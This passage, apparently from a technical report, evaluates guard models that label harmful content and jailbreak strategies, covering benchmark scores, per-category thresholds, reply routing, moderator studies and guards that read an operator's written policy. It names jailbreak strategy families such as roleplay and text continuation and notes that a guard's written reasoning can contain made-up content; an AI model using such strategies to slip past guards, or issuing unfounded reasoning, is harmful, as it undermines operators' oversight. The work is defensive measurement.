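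These category tests appear to contain only unsafe prompts, because the scores fit the previous section's formula for such tests. LR-Guard's score of 84.85 corresponds to catching 28 of 38 prompts. LR-Guard learned from ARBITER, a slower guard that writes out its reasoning. ARBITER scored 86.57, which corresponds to catching 29 prompts, one more than LR-Guard. Because the test has so few prompts, LR-Guard's true detection rate for this category could plausibly be from 58% to 85%.

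Stepanov and Smechov tested category names directly, on 17 tasks from public benchmarks. They compared two versions of Opir with GLiGuard and another encoder guard, Gliner-Guard-Omni. The table gives accuracy on five of the tasks:

| Task | Opir, large | Opir, multilingual | GLiGuard | Gliner-Guard-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, prompt categories | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Aegis, categories | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
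| HarmBench, prompts | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| OR-Bench, hard harmless prompts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| JailbreakBench, specific behaviours | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.72 |

The large Opir model's accuracy ranged from 0.26 to 0.94 across all 17 tasks and averaged 0.54. GLiGuard's listed scores average 0.42, although the paper reports an average of 0.40. Opir's training data included parts of Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix, so the model was trained on examples in their style and probably on their category names. Excluding the first two tasks in the table reduces Opir's lead over GLiGuard from 12 points to 8.

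The best guard also depends on the task. Opir's multilingual version beats the large one by 45 points on JailbreakBench's behaviours but loses to it by 16 points on WildGuardMix's categories. Operators choosing a guard for its category labels would have to test it on their own list of categories.

Stepanov and Smechov left out guards that write their answers as text, such as Qwen3Guard, because these don't return a score for every category. This rules out many of the guards an operator might consider, even though a tester can still compare the categories these guards write with the gold labels, as Mo and colleagues did.

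### Rare categories

Only 70 texts in GuardZoo are labelled as child abuse and nothing else. The next smallest groups are mental health crisis, with 132, and terrorism and organised crime, with 154. If 20% of the 70 child abuse texts were in the test set, it would contain 14. Other texts have the child abuse label along with other labels, but the published counts don't show how many.

With 14 examples, a category score is very uncertain. A guard that catches 10 of 14 has a recall of 71%, but its true recall could plausibly be from 45% to 88%. A tester would need about 80 examples to estimate a recall of about 70% to within 10 points.

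This uncertainty also affects the overall macro category F1. Suppose a guard finds 9 of 14 child abuse texts and wrongly gives that label to 5 others, for a category F1 of 0.64. Finding two more would raise the category F1 to 0.73 and the overall macro score by 0.6 points, which is more than RouteGuard's lead over the best single model on familiar sources.

Scores also vary between training runs. Islam and colleagues trained each version of LR-Guard three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of its unsafe F1 on familiar datasets was between 0.2 and 0.6 points. An average that includes several tiny categories would probably vary more. Mo and colleagues report only one score for each guard, so a difference of 0.45 points could easily be due to chance.

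Specialists may help a small model most on rare categories. At 0.6B, RouteGuard improved macro category F1 by 5.1 points over the single model but micro category F1 by only 0.8, so most of the improvement must have come from categories with few labels. The gap between macro and micro scores was much smaller for the larger single models, which suggests that a bigger model can achieve something similar without specialists.

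### Tests of strategy labels

No published benchmark appears to score how accurately guard models name jailbreak strategies. Wang and colleagues tested guards against five types of attack but measured how often an attack got past the guard and the main model. Stepanov and Smechov tested Opir's jailbreak output only as a yes-or-no answer. On ToxicChat's single jailbreak label, the large Opir model had a macro F1 of 0.66 and GLiGuard had 0.44. Zaratiana and colleagues measured how GLiGuard's strategy labels affected the verdict, which doesn't show whether the labels were right.

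In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small classifier, rather than a guard model, to recognise each strategy. They report accuracy above 80% for every label. But many of the strategies are rare in their labelled data. Character roleplay has 112 examples, text continuation has four and translation has none. A classifier that never used the text continuation label would be right on at least 96% of the labelled prompts, so accuracy above 80% is little evidence that a classifier can recognise that strategy. Precision and recall for each label would be more informative.

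Hawkins and colleagues also trained a jailbreak detector without examples of one strategy and tested it on that strategy. It caught 92% of prompts that appealed to ethics and 96% to 100% of prompts using each of four other strategies. A detector can therefore flag a strategy absent from its training data, but a guard with a fixed list of labels couldn't name it. The classifiers assigned most of the strategy labels in this experiment, so some prompts may have been in the wrong group.

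In the experiment from the previous section, Giarrusso and colleagues did score technique names, but they tested GPT-5, a general-purpose model rather than a guard.

The data for a first test of guards already exist. Giarrusso and colleagues have published their 1,364 labelled conversations, and two other public datasets, SafeDialBench and Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, each have labels for seven techniques. A tester would again have to convert between taxonomies, since GLiGuard's strategies only partly match the Sapienza families. The test would also need harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as the villain's letter to an invented character, for which a guard should return no strategy.

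## What the labels are used for in practice

An operator can use a guard's labels to decide what happens after the guard flags a text, such as which reply the user gets or which moderator sees the case. Commercial services document many uses of this kind, but there is much less evidence that these uses help.

### If the guard misses the home address

Suppose a company's guard checks the request for the villain's letter to the real former partner. The guard has labels for harassment and privacy, and the company has a different procedure for each. If the guard applies only the harassment label, the chatbot declines to write the abusive wording and offers to help with a calmer letter. If the guard applies the privacy label, the chatbot refuses to include somebody else's personal details, and staff who handle exposed addresses review the case.

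| | Guard returns only "harassment" | Guard returns "harassment" and "privacy" |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the user | Offers a calmer letter | Refuses to write a letter with the address in it |
| Reviewers | Harassment team | Harassment and privacy teams |
| Log | Keeps the full text, with the address | Masks the address before storing the text |
| Monthly statistics | One harassment case | One case in each category |

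If the request gets only the harassment label, the user may get a polite letter that still contains the address, and the company's log holds another copy of it. The verdict is "unsafe" with or without the missing label. If the company refused every unsafe request, the missing label would affect only the review and the records.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft return

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a web service that checks text and images for developers and returns a score for each category. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, lists 13 categories, which cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content, violence and illicit activity. Some are narrower versions of others, such as "harassment/threatening". None covers privacy, so even if the endpoint labeled the villain's letter correctly, the company wouldn't learn about the address.

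Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has a shorter list of harms (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades content in each category as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The letter would probably count as violence, and the company would need another tool to find the address. The service also offers blocklists of an operator's own terms, but no operator could list the addresses of all its users' former partners. Neither company's list of harms includes jailbreak strategies.

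For its text categories, OpenAI has published the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Broad category | Score | Narrower category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Sexual, involving minors | 0.872 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Harassment with threats | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Hate with threats | 0.711 |
| Illicit | 0.747 | Illicit and violent | 0.725 |

The narrower category has the lower score in every pair. This may be partly because narrower categories are rarer, and a guard that guessed at random would score only the share of texts in the category. An operator who wants urgent review for threats and ordinary review for other harassment still has to rely on the narrower label, which scores 0.637.

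These are OpenAI's own measurements, and a single score per category can't show whether the endpoint treats all speakers alike. If it wrongly labels 2% of harmless posts as harassment, the rate could be 1% for nine tenths of users and 11% for the remaining tenth, who might write in a dialect that the classifier mislabels. A platform that suspends accounts after repeated harassment labels would then wrongly suspend members of the smaller group far more often. To check for this, an auditor would need to measure each category's false positive rate separately on harmless posts from each group.

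### Separate thresholds

An operator may want to flag a possible threat on weak evidence and a possible swear word only on strong evidence. If a score can be read as a probability, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

t = A / (A + M)

where A is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed case. An operator who thinks a missed threat nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag threats at 0.1. For profanity, if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 0.75. A single score for "unsafe" doesn't allow this, because 0.3 could mean a possible threat or a possible swear word. The formula also assumes good calibration, which many guards lack.

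In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer describes an image that the endpoint flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35. The developer wanted to publish harmless pictures that happened to show a weapon or a skull. They asked whether to set a separate threshold for each category, with no tolerance for sexual content involving minors.

Documentation from other companies gives examples of such settings. Sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* acts on harassment scores above 0.7 and hate scores above 0.6. WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation* uses a severity scale from 0 to 7 and lists thresholds of 3 for self-harm, 4 for hate and violence, and 5 for sexual content. An operator would have to test these thresholds on its own traffic before relying on them.

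WSO2's thresholds apply to severity, while NVIDIA's apply to the classifier's confidence. A guard can assign high confidence to a mild insult, so raising a confidence threshold won't reliably let mild cases through, as BingoGuard's tests showed. With severity levels, an operator can allow a fist fight in a story but block graphic torture. By default, Microsoft filters text at medium severity and above.

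YuFeng-XGuard has a threshold for each category but checks only the one for the most probable category. Suppose it gives the villain's letter a probability of 0.45 for threats, 0.40 for privacy and 0.15 for safe, and the operator has set thresholds of 0.5 for threats and 0.3 for privacy. The guard passes the letter because threats, the most probable category, is below 0.5, even though privacy is above 0.3. A multi-label guard would compare each score with its own threshold and flag the letter for privacy. In its published tests, *YuFeng-XGuard* used 0.5 for all prompts and 0.8 for all responses, so the results don't show whether separate thresholds for each category help.

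### Different replies for different harms

A category also lets an operator choose the reply. NVIDIA's sample code gives one message for violence and another for inappropriate content. Similarly, a developer could give a crisis line number for self-harm and a plain refusal for weapons.

Choosing a reply by category is harder when a text contains several harms. NVIDIA's code stops at the first category that matches, so the order of the checks determines the reply. If a man writes that he is going to shoot his former partner and then himself, and the check for weapons comes first, he gets a refusal and no crisis line. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* advises operators to write down which policy takes precedence when a text violates several. For the man's message, it would be better to combine the replies, which is possible only if the guard returns both labels.

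Messages in the same broad category may need different replies. For example, OpenAI's endpoint has separate labels for the intent to self-harm and instructions for it. A reply to someone who expresses intent should offer support, and a reply to a request for instructions should also withhold the method. The endpoint detects intent better than instructions, with scores of 0.826 and 0.673.

The developer has to build the software that acts on the labels. OpenAI can return moderation scores together with a generated answer, but the main model still writes the answer as usual. Users are protected only if the developer's software checks the scores before showing the text.

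OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a more elaborate arrangement for the company's own products. Small, fast classifiers pick out messages about domains such as biology or self-harm, and a slower reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, then reviews them. Safety Reasoner also classifies the main model's outputs under a detailed taxonomy to determine how best to respond. OpenAI uses it in systems including GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. When launching a new model, the company often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

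The arrangement reserves the compute-intensive reasoning model for the texts most likely to need it, but that model never reviews a text that the fast classifiers miss. If the classifiers catch 98% of the harmful texts in a domain and the reasoning model recognises 90% of those, the system catches about 88%. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI evidently considers the result worth the money, but it doesn't compare outcomes with those of a simpler system that only blocks or allows. Sample code like NVIDIA's also doesn't show that people fare better when they are referred to a crisis line than when they are refused.

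### Do labels help human moderators?

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) measured whether explanations make moderators faster. Twenty-five professional moderators at Snapchat decided whether posts broke the platform's rules. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the rule that the post supposedly broke, which is close to what a harm category provides. In the third, they saw the post with its key phrases highlighted and tagged, for instance as the target of the abuse or as a dehumanising comparison.

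On average, moderators spent 18.14 seconds on a post. The table shows how the explanations changed this, compared with the post alone:

| Shown with the post | Change in time per post | Moderators who got faster | No significant change | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | +0.02 s | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Tagged phrases | −1.34 s | 36% | 52% | 12% |

Naming the rule saved no time, and the margin of error makes a saving of more than about 0.6 seconds unlikely. Tagged phrases cut the time by 7.4%, or about 22 minutes per 1,000 posts. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly.

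The order of the settings may have affected the results. All three moderators who were slower with tagged phrases had seen that setting first, when the posts were still unfamiliar. Calabrese and colleagues varied the order between moderators, which should remove most of this effect from the averages.

In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the tagged phrases. When they saw just the rule, 80% looked at it only when in doubt and 12% ignored it. The moderators already knew the policy, so they learned little from a rule's name that they couldn't see from the post. New moderators might learn more from it.

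The experiment probably used better explanations than a guard would produce. The tags came from human annotations, which the researchers had improved, and 80% of the posts had a correct explanation. The best published model for producing such tags had an F1 of about 53%. Some moderators still complained about the mistakes. Wrong explanations did not significantly lower the moderators' accuracy, but Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that they can change crowdworkers' minds.

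All the posts in the experiment came from a hate speech dataset, so moderators always knew roughly what to look for. A category might save more time in a mixed queue of threats, drug sales and self-harm. The experiment also didn't test routing, where labels could help send posts to the right moderator even if they don't speed up the review itself.

The results suggest that a guard should name the harm and also point to the evidence, as LR-Guard does. In the villain's letter, highlighting the home address may help a reviewer more than the label "privacy" would.

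### Audit logs and attack trends

Operators also keep labels so they can review decisions later. The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard suggests having the guard return the identifier of the violated rule if a team tracks enforcement by rule. An auditor can then pull every case under one rule and check whether moderators treated them alike.

A guard's written reasoning needs more caution. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the reasoning can contain made-up content that doesn't match the policy the guard was given. An auditor should therefore compare the text with the rule itself.

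Strategy labels could show which jailbreak techniques are spreading. The labels don't have to be right every time for this, but errors distort the trend. If a share p of N prompts uses a technique, and the guard has a recall of r and a false positive rate of f for that label, the expected number of labelled prompts is

N × [rp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are roleplay attacks, and a guard detects roleplay with 60% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It labels about 1,590 prompts as roleplay, of which 990 are false positives. If the number of attacks doubles to 2,000 in the same total, the guard labels about 2,180 prompts as roleplay, so the operator sees an increase of only 37%.

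An operator who knows r and f can correct for this. With q as the share of prompts that receive the label, the true share is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

For the first count, q is 1.59% and the formula returns the correct 1%. But testers would first have to measure recall and the false positive rate for each strategy, and those rates would have to stay the same. If many users take up creative writing, or the developer updates the guard, the roleplay count can jump without any new attacks.

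### Guards that read the operator's policy

A company that needs a label OpenAI and Microsoft don't offer, such as privacy, can use a guard that reads a policy together with the text it classifies. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The operator writes a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and a few examples near the boundary. The guard reasons about the text and returns its decision in the format the operator specified.

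For the villain's letter, the company could forbid revealing a private person's address. It could include the letter to the real former partner as an example of a violation and the letter to an invented character as an example of what to allow. The company can change the rule later by editing a paragraph, without retraining the model.

SingGuard and YuFeng-XGuard combine a built-in taxonomy with rules that the operator can add or change. *SingGuard* reports a test of whether the guard really follows such changes. Its 2,000 examples fall into four equal groups. The table shows the accuracy of SingGuard with step-by-step reasoning and of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model:

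| Under the default policy | Under the operator's rules | SingGuard | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Still safe | 91.6% | 94.4% |
| Unsafe | Still unsafe, because of a new rule | 75.8% | 52.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe, because no active rule covers it | 72.2% | 73.8% |
| Safe | Unsafe, because of a new rule | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Average | | 74.2% | 64.7% |

A guard that ignored the operator's rules and kept to the default policy would average 50%. SingGuard did better, but it still missed 43% of the texts that only a new rule forbade. A company's ban on revealing addresses would be such a rule if the default policy allowed it. SingGuard also flagged 28% of the texts that the operator's rules no longer covered.

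Alibaba's team tested YuFeng-XGuard on two benchmarks of its own. One added new rules for an online shop, and the other widened or narrowed existing categories:

| | New rules: recall | New rules: precision | Changed categories: recall | Changed categories: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

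All three models raised few false alarms under the new rules, but when the boundary of an existing category moved, between a third and a half of their flags were wrong. Dropping part of a familiar category may be harder for a model than learning an unfamiliar one. Alibaba's guard had an advantage because it was trained on synthetic rule changes of the same kinds. Qwen3-32B, a larger general-purpose model, had the highest F1 on both benchmarks, but it has to write out its reasoning before each decision.

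The wording of the policy may also affect the score. OpenAI measured an F1 of 79.9 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on ToxicChat, using a short prompt based on its internal policies. Alibaba's team gave the same model the annotation standards from Alibaba's own training data and measured 71.0. Other settings may have differed too. A fixed classifier takes no policy prompt, so its score can't vary with the wording of one.

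### Several policies at once

A guard of this type has to apply two policies to return both "harassment" and "privacy". An operator can put both policies in one prompt or run the guard once for each. The user guide for gpt-oss-safeguard reports that additional policies cause "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy" and recommends experimenting with adding and removing them.

Length may be one reason. Early testing suggested that the guard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it gives reasonable results at about 10,000. OpenAI suggests compressing each policy in a long set to 300–600 tokens. At that length, a taxonomy with 14 categories, like GLiGuard's, would take 4,200 to 8,400 tokens.

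In an internal test, OpenAI gave several models multiple policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy:

| Model | All policies right |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

Training on policies clearly helped, since both safeguard models beat the gpt-oss models they came from by more than 11 points. The low absolute scores are harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were five and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten, it would mean about 93%.

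OpenAI also doesn't report how the models did on the same texts with one policy at a time, so the test can't show how much combining policies reduces accuracy. SingGuard's developers say that checking rules separately is more reliable in practice because unrelated rules interfere with each other in a joint prompt, but they give no accuracy figures. A direct comparison would check the same texts against the same policies, separately and together, and count the errors on each policy.

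Running the guard once per rule adds delay. SingGuard reduces this delay by processing the text once and then checking all the rules in parallel. It blocks attention between rules, so each check can use only the text and its own rule. With 30 rules, checking in parallel made the smallest SingGuard model more than five times as fast.

Separate checks also prevent the order of the rules from affecting which violations the guard reports. SingGuard's output format can list several violated rules, but its training examples with reasoning conclude with the first rule that the text breaks. If harassment comes before privacy in the list, the guard may learn to report only harassment for the villain's letter.

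### Fixed taxonomy or written policy?

OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. Fixed classifiers also need less compute and run faster. SingGuard takes 0.43 seconds per text when it answers directly and 7.28 seconds when it reasons through the rules. A hybrid mode, which reasons only when confidence in the first verdict is low, averages 0.67 seconds and loses little accuracy on changed policies.

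A written policy makes more sense for a harm that is new, specific to one product or too rare to supply thousands of examples. It also lets an operator test a rule before enforcing it, by running old texts through the guard and looking for any that the rule flags by mistake.

Frequent policy edits make label statistics hard to compare over time. If the definition of harassment changes in March, a rise in harassment labels in April may come from the new wording. The log should record which version of the policy the guard used. Running the guard on the same sample of texts under both versions would show how much of the rise comes from the edit.

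An operator can use a fast classifier for common harms such as threats, and a guard with a written policy to check a smaller selection of texts for exposed addresses. The operator can't select those texts by the harassment label alone, because a polite letter can also reveal an address.
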